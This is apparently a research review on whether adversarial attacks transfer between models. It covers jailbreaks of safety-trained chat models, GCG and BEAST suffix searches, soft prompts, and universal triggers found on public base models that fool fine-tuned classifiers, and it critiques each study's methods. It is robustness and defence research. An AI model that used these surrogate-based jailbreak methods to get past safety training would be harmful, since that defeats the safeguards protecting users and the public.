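Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers to about 95% accuracy, using the same design and data but different random starting points. They prepared a single change to make 20 images of one class look like another class to one or more of the models, then tried it on the others. Pixel changes worked almost as well on the other models as on the original ones. Changes to the representations worked on the original models but rarely on the others, except for some at the first layer, where the models may not have diverged much yet. Preparing these changes on up to seven models at once did not seem to help.

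The comparison is good because the models differ so little, but the pixel changes were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, even the strictest limit let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its range. Changes that large might make the images resemble the target class, which would be a less interesting reason for them to transfer.

Gupta and colleagues tested language models with soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors fed into the model in place of word embeddings, so nobody could type them into a chatbot. They used eight models with about 1 to 15 billion parameters, in three groups that each had the same number of embedding dimensions. Soft prompts that made one safety-trained model comply with harmful requests almost never worked on another model in its group. The method was unstable and often failed even on the model used to prepare the prompts, which weakens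 this evidence against transfer. For evidence that adversarial text does transfer between language models, the researchers relied on earlier work by Zou and colleagues, which had different targets.

One study tested text attacks on 16 chat models that accept pictures. It used GCG on two models at a time, the surrogates, and tried the resulting text, without pictures, on the other 14. The success rate of a single attack could range from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and tended to be higher when the target was built on the same language model as the surrogates. Text attacks can therefore transfer without querying the target, but using text does not guarantee transfer.

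The theory also predicts that representation attacks should transfer when two models' representations line up. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved versions along the way. Soft prompts did transfer between these versions, often with no loss of success. The versions had almost identical representations of the same text, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. (Fine-tuned versions of one public base model are an important case for text attacks too.)

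A second measure, CKA, compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to each other, which a rotation does not affect. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99, while others scored around 0.4. A pair with a high CKA and a cosine similarity near zero looks like the case in the proof, with two similar arrangements turned in different directions. But the formula in the paper doesn't subtract the average representation first. If the representations within each model share a large component, the score can be close to 1 even when the models otherwise arrange the inputs quite differently.

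The explanation for pictures is less convincing than the one for text. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts as a change to the representation in these chat models, because an added component converts it into vectors for a language model that was trained on text. They found that the converted pictures differed greatly between models. But they count a picture as data in an image classifier. The theory gives no way to tell in advance which kind of input counts as data for a given model, so it is easier to apply once we know what transferred.

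### Agreement on ordinary inputs is not enough

The proof that text attacks transfer perfectly assumes that both networks give the same output for every possible input, including the attacker's, so it nearly assumes its conclusion. We know much less about how far real models agree. Two good spam filters agree on most ordinary emails, but this doesn't imply that they agree on emails altered to fool one of them, which are rare or absent in the filters' training and test data.

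Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which attacks stopped transferring between two models. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a signal to two pixels in the middle of each image, with opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The linear model can't use this signal, because neither pixel is informative by itself, but the quadratic model can multiply the two and relies heavily on the result. After training on the new images, both models were still easy to fool, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other because they had learned different ways to do the same task.

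Real text classifiers can differ in this way too. Jin and colleagues altered long film reviews to fool a small convolutional network, but the altered reviews barely affected BERT, even though both models classified ordinary reviews well.

An attack can still transfer when the two models' scores differ. Suppose that a positive score means "spam" and that the surrogate and target filters' scores for an altered email differ by at most 2 points. If the attacker lowers the surrogate's score to −3, the target's score can't be higher than −1, so the attack transfers. If they stop at −0.5, the target's score could be as high as 1.5, and the attack may fail. Tramèr and colleagues measured this advantage of going well past the boundary. But a query-free attacker doesn't know how far the two scores differ on an altered email, because finding out requires querying the target.

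Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Their proof is a strong reason not to expect an attack on one model's representation to work on an unrelated model. It also shows why attacks on the text can transfer, but measuring how often they do requires experiments.

### Similar chat models and shared weaknesses

The largest of these experiments, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), tested 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained chat model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Each model received the same 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 known methods to 313 harmful requests. The inputs came from an existing benchmark, so nobody adjusted them to any target's answers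 during the test.

Every model gave ten responses to each input, and a judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 according to how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength on the first model, the source, was its average score across the ten responses. The jailbreak counted as a success on the second model, the target, if the best of the ten responses scored at least 0.5. This criterion is generous to the attacker because it allows ten tries per input.

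To compare two models' representations, Angell and colleagues gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, which are the prompts with the most similar representations. They divided the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models by the number found in at least one. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their two lists contain 150 different neighbours per prompt, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which corresponds to sharing about 67 of the 100 neighbours.

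With 20 models, there are 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted whether it would succeed on the target. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which left 190 results.

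For every pair of highly similar models, an attack's strength on the source model was a good guide to its strength on the target. For less similar models, it was a good guide for some pairs and a poor one for others. High similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for this kind of transfer, but not necessary.

AUROC shows whether testing inputs on a surrogate first would help a query-free attacker choose between them. The results suggest that it would, provided the surrogate resembles the target. But AUROC doesn't measure how often jailbreaks succeed. A target that resists 99% of the inputs could still have an AUROC of 0.95 if the few that worked were among the strongest on the source.

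The relation between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues conclude that it becomes stronger as models grow. The evidence for this is thin, because only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs. Three of the six are versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, so much of the pattern could come from the difference between pairs of closely related models and pairs of unrelated ones. A tighter relation means that similarity predicts transfer more consistently between larger models, not that those models are easier to fool.

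Similar abilities might also explain part of the correlation. Some of the inputs disguise the request in ways that only a capable model can decode. These inputs could fool two capable models that also represent ordinary text similarly, without the similar representations causing the transfer.

These results are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that the representations of independent models point in unrelated directions, while text attacks can still transfer between them. A rotation changes the coordinates of every representation but preserves the distances between them. Each prompt therefore keeps the same neighbours, so the rotation does not affect Angell and colleagues' measure. If the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof differ only by a rotation, they would have the highest possible similarity score of 1. A soft prompt would still usually fail to transfer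 between them, but text would transfer perfectly, and Angell and colleagues tested only text.

The proof also allows for the model pairs that had low similarity but good transfer. Q can be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches the representation in some directions. Stretching changes which prompts are closest together, so two networks could compute the same function and still get a low similarity score. It is unknown whether this happened in the less similar pairs.

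Angell and colleagues also found that training a source model on a target's answers to harmless requests made the two models more similar and increased transfer, although this requires querying the target. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transfer, reports that attacks transfer more often between more similar models within a family.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied a model's refusal direction, the direction in its internal representation that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Text appended to one request to overcome refusal also worked on other requests mainly when it moved the representation far from refusal. Similarity in meaning between the requests mattered only slightly. Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests within one model.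 In the one pair of models compared, attacks transferred better from the more strongly aligned Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) to the less aligned Qwen2.5 (3 billion) than in the other direction.

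## Attacks prepared on a public base model and used on its fine-tuned versions

A target's public base model is an unusually close surrogate, because the two have the same architecture and vocabulary and the target's training started from the base model's parameters. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples for image classifiers transferred better between a network and its fine-tuned version than between independently trained networks. For text classifiers, the benefit seems to depend heavily on the kind of fine-tuning.

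### How much of the base model survives

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT-base with versions of it fine-tuned for three tasks. It measured how similar each pair of tokens in a sample of 5,000 was in the representations of the base model and of a fine-tuned one, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means both models arrange the tokens in the same way.

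Fine-tuning hardly changed the layers nearest the input. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the score was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The model fine-tuned on SQuAD stayed close to the base model through layer 7 of 12 and then diverged sharply, while one fine-tuned to parse grammar diverged from layer 4 or 5. On MNLI, fine-tuning only the last two layers gave nearly the same accuracy as fine-tuning all of them.

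*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) found the same pattern in BERT on other tasks, with a similarity of about 1.0 in the first layers and a marked drop after layer 10. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that even the higher layers keep some of their original arrangement, with a correlation above 0.5.

Larger models also stay close to their base. *REEF* (2024) used CKA to compare Llama 2 7B with other models, and the average score was 0.96 for models derived from it and 0.24 for unrelated ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that CKA can be far too high when there are few samples and many dimensions. But that error would raise the scores of unrelated models too, so it probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

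Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the representations of text from the new task much more than those of ordinary Wikipedia sentences. This could help an attacker who inserts text unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, because the fine-tuned model may still process that text much as the base model does.

### Two ways to build a classifier

In conventional fine-tuning, engineers add a new classification layer to the base model. With BERT and RoBERTa, this layer reads the representation of a special token at the start of the text, and the score of each label is

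score(label) = w_label · h_start

where h_start is that representation and w_label is a vector of new parameters, which start out random.

Prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into filling in a blank, which is what these models learned to do in pretraining. For example, engineers can put "It was ___." in front of a film review and count "good" as positive and "bad" as negative. Leaving out some details, the score of the positive label is

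score(positive) = e_good · h_blank

where h_blank is the representation at the blank and e_good is the vector for "good" in the model's existing word-prediction layer. All the parameters can still change in fine-tuning, but the model can already do the task roughly before it starts. This makes the method useful when there are only a few training examples. It also means that the public base model contains nearly the whole classifier, including the layer that gives the answer.

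### Searching for triggers with plain text

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this without knowing the target's task. They used the public RoBERTa-large model and passages from Wikipedia to look for triggers, short phrases that would disrupt any classifier built on that model. (They also studied an attacker who tampers with the base model before its release, which is a different threat.)

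They hid one word in each passage and searched for a phrase that made RoBERTa as unlikely as possible to predict it. The search minimised

L(t) = the average of log p(hidden word | passage with phrase t inserted)

For example, if a phrase lowers the probability of the hidden word from 50% to 1%, the logarithm falls from −0.7 to −4.6. The search started from random words, used gradients to choose replacements, and kept the five best phrases at each step. The researchers put the blank near the beginning or end of the passage, and the phrase close to the blank, to imitate the templates that engineers use.

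They then inserted the phrases into texts for six tasks, using RoBERTa classifiers that had learned each task from 16 or 64 examples per class. The search had not involved any of these tasks or classifiers. They built each prompt-based classifier with four different templates and averaged the results. The table shows the success rates of five-token phrases, with results for conventionally fine-tuned models on the right:

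| Task | Prompt-based: accuracy before attack | Random phrases | Triggers | Conventional: accuracy before attack | Random phrases | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9% | 17.7% | 36.0% | 85.5% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Fake news | 76.8% | 12.8% | 61.8% | 86.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Hate speech | 81.8% | 29.2% | 51.1% | 81.5% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Long film reviews | 85.7% | 8.1% | 43.7% | 80.0% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
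| Short film reviews | 85.5% | 33.0% | 62.6% | 78.1% | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| News topics | 87.1% | 5.6% | 43.9% | 86.1% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Average | 83.8% | 17.7% | 49.9% | 82.9% | 7.0% | 9.3% |

The triggers caused the prompt-based models to misclassify about half of the texts they had first classified correctly, which lowered accuracy to about 42%. Random phrases caused far fewer errors.

However, Xu and colleagues tried three triggers on each text and counted a success if any of them worked. The average success rate of a single trigger is therefore between a third of the combined rate and the full combined rate, or 17% to 50%. The random phrases also had three tries, so the comparison with them is fair.

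On the five tasks with two labels, a success rate near 50% could also occur because the trigger makes the model give every text the same label, which would flip about half of the correct answers. This would still be a serious failure in a hate-speech filter, but an attacker who needs a particular wrong label might not get it.

The results also depended heavily on the template. On news topics, the standard deviation across the four templates was 38 percentage points, almost as large as the average success rate. Templates that included ordinary words, such as "It was", were more robust than those with only a blank. A query-free attacker usually doesn't know the template, so they can't tell how well the trigger will work.

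These triggers are fairly easy to remove because they don't fit the surrounding text. Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 to delete any word whose removal made the text more predictable. This cut the attack's success rate from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech and from 62.6% to 14.4% on short film reviews, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 5.0 and 2.5 points.

### Triggers that also work on other base models

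Many of the triggers look like scraps of web pages, such as button labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learned false associations from badly cleaned web pages in its pretraining data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same triggers worked on prompt-based classifiers built from BERT-large, which was pretrained only on books and Wikipedia.

The five-token triggers succeeded on about 41% of texts with BERT and 50% with RoBERTa. The three-token triggers succeeded on 39% with BERT, which the attacker had not used, and 36% with RoBERTa. The two models may differ in how easy they are to fool, so a better test of inheritance would compare triggers found on BERT with triggers found on RoBERTa, using the same BERT classifiers as targets. Testing random phrases on BERT would also help, since inserting any text might account for some of the 41%.

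*LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) extended the attack by also rewarding phrases whose words are likely to follow one another. The best triggers from several search settings fooled prompt-based RoBERTa classifiers more than 70% of the time on every task, and almost always on three of the six. A query-free attacker, however, would not know which setting to choose. The more natural phrases were harder to filter out, and some of the weaker triggers had higher success rates after filtering than before.

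The same kind of trigger did better than random phrases on versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned for the tasks. On GPT-3.5, which Xu and Wang did not fine-tune, the success rate ranged from 24% to 64%. It was highest on fake news, where GPT-3.5 was only 55% accurate without an attack, barely better than guessing. Xu and Wang also did not compare the triggers with random phrases on GPT-3.5. Still, the results on BERT and Llama 2 suggest that much of the weakness is common to many language models and only part of it is specific to the base model.

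### Why the conventional models resisted

A conventional classifier has no blank to fill, so Xu and colleagues changed the search. They looked for phrases that moved the base model's representation of the start token as far as possible:

maximise the average of ‖h_start(x) − h_start(x with phrase t inserted)‖

These triggers were barely better than random phrases (9.3% against 7.0%). With three tokens, they were slightly worse (4.0% against 4.8%). Access to the base model therefore gave this attacker almost no advantage.

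Xu and colleagues attribute this to a drastic shift in the start token's representation during fine-tuning. Inserting the trigger hardly changed that representation in the fine-tuned model, but it usually did change the representation at the blank in the prompt-based models. This suggests that the inherited weakness lies in how the model fills in blanks, and that a classifier can share most of its parameters with the base model without being vulnerable.

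The new classification layer may be another obstacle. Suppose a phrase changes a representation by δ. In a prompt-based model, the gap between the scores of "good" and "bad" changes by

(e_good − e_bad) · δ

and the vectors in this formula come from the public model, apart from any changes in fine-tuning. In a conventional model, the corresponding change is

(w_positive − w_negative) · δ

and the w vectors don't exist until the company trains them. A phrase can cause a large change δ that has no effect on the label because it is at right angles to the direction that the new layer uses, as with the rotated network in Gupta and colleagues' proof.

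We can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the new layer and how much from the token it reads. RoBERTa's pretraining gives the start token no task of its own, so fine-tuning has to turn that token's representation into a useful summary of the text. An experiment could separate the two causes by adding a new classification layer that reads the representation at the blank instead.

The conventional models may also be more robust in general. Random phrases, which are chosen without any knowledge of the base model, fooled them 7.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the prompt-based models. It isn't clear whether both kinds of model were trained on the same number of examples. This matters because the triggers were less effective against prompt-based models trained on more examples. Xu and Wang cite a 2023 comparison on AdvGLUE in which prompt-based models were again less robust than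 fully fine-tuned ones.

The negative result also applies to only one way of searching for triggers. The triggers for conventional models targeted the final representation, which fine-tuning changes most. An attack could instead target the earlier layers, which fine-tuning leaves nearly intact. This approach works well on images.

### Attacking the layers that change least

In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) looked for a single pattern of small pixel changes that would mislead any classifier fine-tuned from a public image model. They chose the pattern to produce unusually strong activations in the public model's first layers, and changed each pixel by at most 5% of its range. As in Xu and colleagues' test, the attacker knew nothing about the target's task.

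They used three public models and fine-tuned each on ten tasks. With the pattern added, the average error rate was 72.2% for one model, 77.8% for another and 95.3% for the third, which was a transformer. (These rates include images that the models would have got wrong anyway, and they vary a lot. One fine-tuned model misread only 11.4% of altered photographs of house numbers.)

The pattern that fooled the base model most often did not transfer best to the fine-tuned versions. With one of the three models, an older method fooled the base model on 88% of images but caused an average error rate of only 44% after fine-tuning. A simple version of Ban and Dong's method fooled the base model on just 37% of images but caused an average error rate of 67% after fine-tuning. An attacker who tests patterns only on the base model could therefore choose one that transfers less well. Attacks on lower layers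 transferred better than attacks on higher ones.

The new output layers that these classifiers needed for their new sets of labels did not protect them. But an attacker can't make the same kind of change to text, because words can't each be altered by 5%. Xu and colleagues' search did not test whether a sequence of real words could disrupt the early layers of a text classifier as effectively.

### Classifiers built on public text encoders

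The 2020 study *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* attacked text classifiers made by adding new output layers to a public encoder, and succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. The attacker knew which encoder the target used, but also needed to send the target some queries beforehand.

Most of the tests used GloVe, a public list of word vectors that predates BERT, with an LSTM on top. The attacker asked the target to classify 1,000 single words, then trained a small model to predict from the GloVe vectors how strongly any other word would favour each label. The attacker could then alter any number of texts without further queries by replacing up to a fifth of the words with neighbours that favoured the wrong label. This worked on about 97% of film reviews and 80% of news articles labelled as real or fake. For online discussion posts, the rate was 75% with six topics and 41% with twenty, where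 the attacker had to produce one particular wrong topic.

The study also tested how much the public GloVe vectors helped the attacker. When the company left them unchanged, the attacker's small model predicted the favoured labels of unqueried words with 89.3% accuracy. When the company fine-tuned them, accuracy fell to 62.4%, which removed most of the advantage over vectors unrelated to GloVe (52.5%).

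Yet with the same limits on word changes, the attack fooled the fake-news classifier about 80% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 65% when the vectors stayed fixed. The attacker had queried the 1,000 most common words, so it already had direct scores for much of a typical article. The high success rate may therefore be due more to the queries, and to the classifier's reliance on individual words, than to what the classifier inherited from GloVe.

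The word-replacement attack didn't work on a BERT classifier trained on the same news articles. Two other attacks worked, but neither is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base model. One shortened real articles, which cut the classifier's accuracy on them from about 90% to 12%. In the training data, 72% of the real articles reached BERT's limit of 512 tokens, compared with 45% of the fake ones, so the classifier had learned to treat short articles as fake. That weakness came from the fine-tuning data, and an attacker could exploit it without downloading BERT.

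The other attack added sentences from a real article to short fake articles, to bring the fake articles' representations in the public BERT model closer to the real one's. It fooled the classifier 39% of the time. But the added sentences also made the articles longer, and this classifier associated length with real news. Adding the same number of sentences from another fake article would have shown how much of the 39% was due to length alone.

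### Longer fine-tuning

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks prepared on a base model become less effective as further fine-tuning moves the model away from that base. Xu and colleagues found that more training examples weakened their triggers, but Ban and Dong found that longer training made their attacks on image models more effective. On one task, their fine-tuned model classified 55% of altered images correctly after five passes through the training data and 29% after 19, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose by 1.6 percentage points. A likely reason is that the model was becoming less robust in general, an effect of fine-tuning that *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports.

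Whether an attack still works after fine-tuning may depend more on how many parameters change than on how long the training lasts. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices. Attacks prepared on the public image model still worked after LoRA, but full fine-tuning greatly reduced their effect.

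The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, also affects how close the target stays to its base. In the attack that added real sentences to fake news, the company had fine-tuned BERT with a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of what Xu and colleagues used for RoBERTa. A rate of 0.001 made the attack difficult but reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 70%. Engineers normally use rates between these two, which the study did not test.

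*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial inputs transferred better to a chat model when they were prepared on its pretrained source than when they were prepared on unrelated models. For chat models that accept images, however, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that adversarial images that worked on the base model often failed after full fine-tuning.

Traces of the base model can survive far more training than ordinary fine-tuning involves. *FNF* (2026) could still identify a model's origin from its internal activity after further training on 700 billion tokens. But the study didn't test attacks, and a resemblance strong enough to identify the base model may be too weak for an attack to transfer.

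### Keeping the base model secret

A company can also decline to say which model it started from. The attacker then has to guess, or prepare inputs that work on several popular base models. The results on BERT suggest that a wrong guess would not always weaken the attack much, at least against prompt-based classifiers.

Keeping the base model's identity secret offers little protection if the attacker can query the target. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a model's parent by comparing the two models' outputs, which often stay similar after fine-tuning. *Stemma* (2026) uses only the target's text responses to test whether two models are related. An attacker could use such a method to find the base model and then prepare the adversarial text offline, but the attack as a whole would no longer be query-free.

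## Fine-tuned classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Public model families usually come in several sizes, so a company that builds a classifier has to choose how large a base model to use. Howe and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether a larger base model makes the classifier harder to fool. They fine-tuned models of very different sizes in the same way and attacked them all with the same methods. All of those methods query the target, so the results are limited evidence about query-free attacks.

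### Two model families and seven tasks

Pythia is a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Unusually, they differ almost only in size, because they share a basic design and were trained on the same text. The classifiers built from them are smaller, at 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, because the classification layer is much smaller than the word-prediction layer it replaces. Howe and colleagues also used models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a newer and far more capable family.

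There were six classification tasks. The table shows accuracy before any attack, taking the worst training run for each model:

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia | Smallest Qwen2.5 | Largest Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
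| Helpful | In which of two conversations a chatbot is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations a chatbot is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests, so it is not a classification task. GPT-4o judges whether the model answered.

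### Three attacks that query the target

All three attacks add tokens to the text. The baseline, RandomToken, draws ten random tokens at a time until a set works, for up to 1,280 draws.

GCG also had ten tokens, and tried 128 single-token replacements in each round. Howe and colleagues ran it separately on every text, for ten rounds on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch and two rounds on the other three classification tasks. They varied the number of rounds to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the rates can't be compared across tasks. Ten rounds come to 1,280 candidates, the same number that RandomToken tries, so any advantage GCG has on the ten-round tasks comes from choosing better candidates.

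BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time. At each step, it extends each of seven unfinished strings in seven ways, then keeps the seven of the resulting 49 that bring the target closest to an error. The original version uses the target to generate candidate next tokens. A classifier can't generate tokens, so a small base model supplied them, but BEAST still used the target's scores to choose which strings to keep.

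A single RandomToken draw would be query-free. An attacker could also avoid queries by running GCG or BEAST on a surrogate model and sending the result to the target, but in these experiments both attacks were always run on the target model itself.

### Success rates by size

On IMDB, larger Pythia models were much harder to fool. GCG succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest model and under 20% against the largest. (These are medians over at least three fine-tuning runs.)

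On the other tasks, larger models were not consistently more robust. On Spam, GCG was more effective against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 123.7 million. On WordLength, increasing model size did not improve robustness.

The trends were weaker in Qwen2.5. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and Helpful showed no clear pattern. One reason is that the largest Qwen2.5 model tested is only 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data matters too. Qwen2.5 was trained on far more text than Pythia, much of it generated by larger models, which may have given even the small versions some of the benefits of size.

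On StrongREJECT, by contrast, every increase in size made the Qwen2.5 chat models harder to attack. These models have had safety training, and the researchers think larger models learn more from each training example. Another possible reason is that the smallest chat model refused only 55.6% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98.1% for the largest. The success rate counts only requests that the model first refused, but a model that refuses little more than half of the requests was probably close to answering many of the ones it refused.

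### How success grows with computation

An attacker who spends more computation succeeds more often, and the increase was smooth for all the models and attacks. Howe and colleagues describe it with a straight line on logarithmic scales. If s is the success rate and C the attacker's computation, then

log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

Here s / (1 − s) is the odds of success, so the odds grow in proportion to C^a. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a is 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a success rate of about 18%. If a is 0.5, the attacker has to quadruple the computation to get the same result.

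The slope matters because two models that look equally robust after ten rounds may differ greatly in robustness after a thousand. When GCG attacked Pythia, the slope generally fell with size on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, so extra computation helped the attacker less against larger models. Size had little effect on the slope on PasswordMatch and WordLength. With BEAST, the trend on Spam reversed, and the slope rose with size. With RandomToken, the slope tended to fall with size on PasswordMatch and rise on WordLength.

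Because larger models cost more to run, the researchers measure the attacker's FLOPs as a share of those used to pretrain the target. Running a model with N parameters on d tokens takes about 2Nd FLOPs, and training it on D tokens takes about 6ND. Every Pythia model learned from about 300 billion tokens, so the cost of running one on d tokens, as a share of its pretraining, is

2Nd / (6N × 300 billion) = d / 900 billion

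The compute for a given number of attack rounds is the same fraction of pretraining compute for every Pythia model, because the number of parameters cancels out. In absolute terms, a round against the largest classifier takes about 1,500 times as many FLOPs as a round against the smallest.

For Pythia, dividing by pretraining compute is therefore equivalent to counting rounds, and larger models generally needed more rounds. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number.

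### Size or model family

Some other studies found that larger models are easier to fool. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark with four tasks: recognising hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. The attacker can query the target without limit and sees its confidence scores. They fine-tuned BERT and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. The larger, newer models were often more vulnerable than the older, smaller ones, and attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT.

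"Up to" means that this was the largest gap. The benchmark's main measure scores each successful attack by how closely the new text resembles the original in meaning and spelling, and scores failures zero. Suppose an attack fools one model on 60% of texts with an average resemblance of 0.7, and another on 80% with an average of 0.5. The attack scores 0.42 against the first model and 0.40 against the second, so the first looks less robust although the attack fools it less often. A high score against Gemma could therefore partly mean that smaller edits were enough to fool it.

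BERT and Gemma also differ in much more than size. BERT learned to fill in hidden words, while Gemma, like GPT-2, learned to predict the next word. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training task from that of having 20 to 60 times as many parameters.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested several sizes from each of three families: T5, OPT and Llama. Their white-box attack uses gradients to find the most influential words, then replaces them with similar words that push the model towards an error. These are some of its success rates:

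| Model | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews | Paraphrase pairs | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million | 84.9% | 73.0% | 95.9% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| T5, 770 million | 83.1% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 29.0% | 24.6% |
| T5, 11 billion | 47.5% | 76.7% | 92.0% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| OPT, 125 million | 23.0% | 15.9% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 27.9% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.6% | 12.9% | 15.5% | 28.3% | 28.0% |
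| OPT, 13 billion | 15.0% | 18.5% | 11.6% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama, 7 billion | 13.5% | 15.3% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13.0% | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.7% | 26.6% |

(Two figures for the largest T5 need a correction. The paper gives both 47.5% and 66.0% for long reviews, but 66.0% is also its figure for a variant called Flan-T5, so it is probably a copying mistake. For news topics it gives 15.3%, but the accuracies beside it, 92.1% before the attack and 84.7% after, work out at 8.1%.)

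On film reviews and paraphrases, model family affects robustness more than size does. The smallest OPT model was fooled on 23.0% of long reviews, about half the rate of a T5 model with nearly 90 times as many parameters. Comparing only those two would suggest that size makes models much less robust. Within families, the effect of size depends on the task. Larger T5 models were far more robust on the two topic tasks but hardly more so on short reviews or paraphrases. OPT improved modestly from smallest to largest on four of the five tasks, and the two Llama models barely differed.

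The gap between families may be partly due to the attack, which changed 7% to 14% of the words in long reviews for T5 but only 3% to 7% for OPT. The attack may have stopped earlier on OPT. Yang and colleagues treat both the high success rate and the large number of changes as signs that T5 is weak, but having to change more words normally means that a model is harder to fool.

The apparent benefit of size also depended on how the researchers built the classifier. They tested the same base OPT models on the same reviews in two ways, first having the model answer with a word such as "positive" and then adding a classification layer. With the layer, attack success on long reviews fell from 31.5% for the smallest model to 16.4% for the largest. Without it, attack success fell from 23.0% to 15.0%, about half as many percentage points.

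### Accuracy before the attack

A model that is better at a task can look more robust even when it isn't. Counting only inputs that the model got right before the attack is meant to prevent this, but the count still includes lucky guesses.

On Harmless, the smallest Pythia model had 59.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Suppose it could reliably classify some examples and performed at chance on the rest. It would then reliably classify about 19% of all examples and get another 41% right by chance, so 68% of its correct answers would be due to chance. For the largest model, with 68.8% accuracy, the share would be 45%.

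Now suppose an attack flips every guess and 20% of the other answers. It would succeed 75% of the time against the smallest model and 56% against the largest, although both are equally robust when they aren't guessing. Real models have varying degrees of confidence instead of either guessing or not, but the bias is in the same direction.

Spam is a fairer test because every model was at least 98% accurate. Larger Pythia models weren't reliably harder to fool on that task. On IMDB, where size helped most, the smallest model was nine points less accurate than the largest. That gap is probably too small to explain the fall in attack success rate from almost 100% to under 20%, so at least part of the improvement is likely to be real.

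A test of question answering has the same problem, more seriously. In *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) replaced a few words in each passage and watched how the target's answers changed. They tested versions of BERT with two to 24 layers on SQuAD and concluded that deeper models are better protected. After the attack, 11.82% of the smallest version's answers exactly matched the correct one, compared with 14.25% for the largest.

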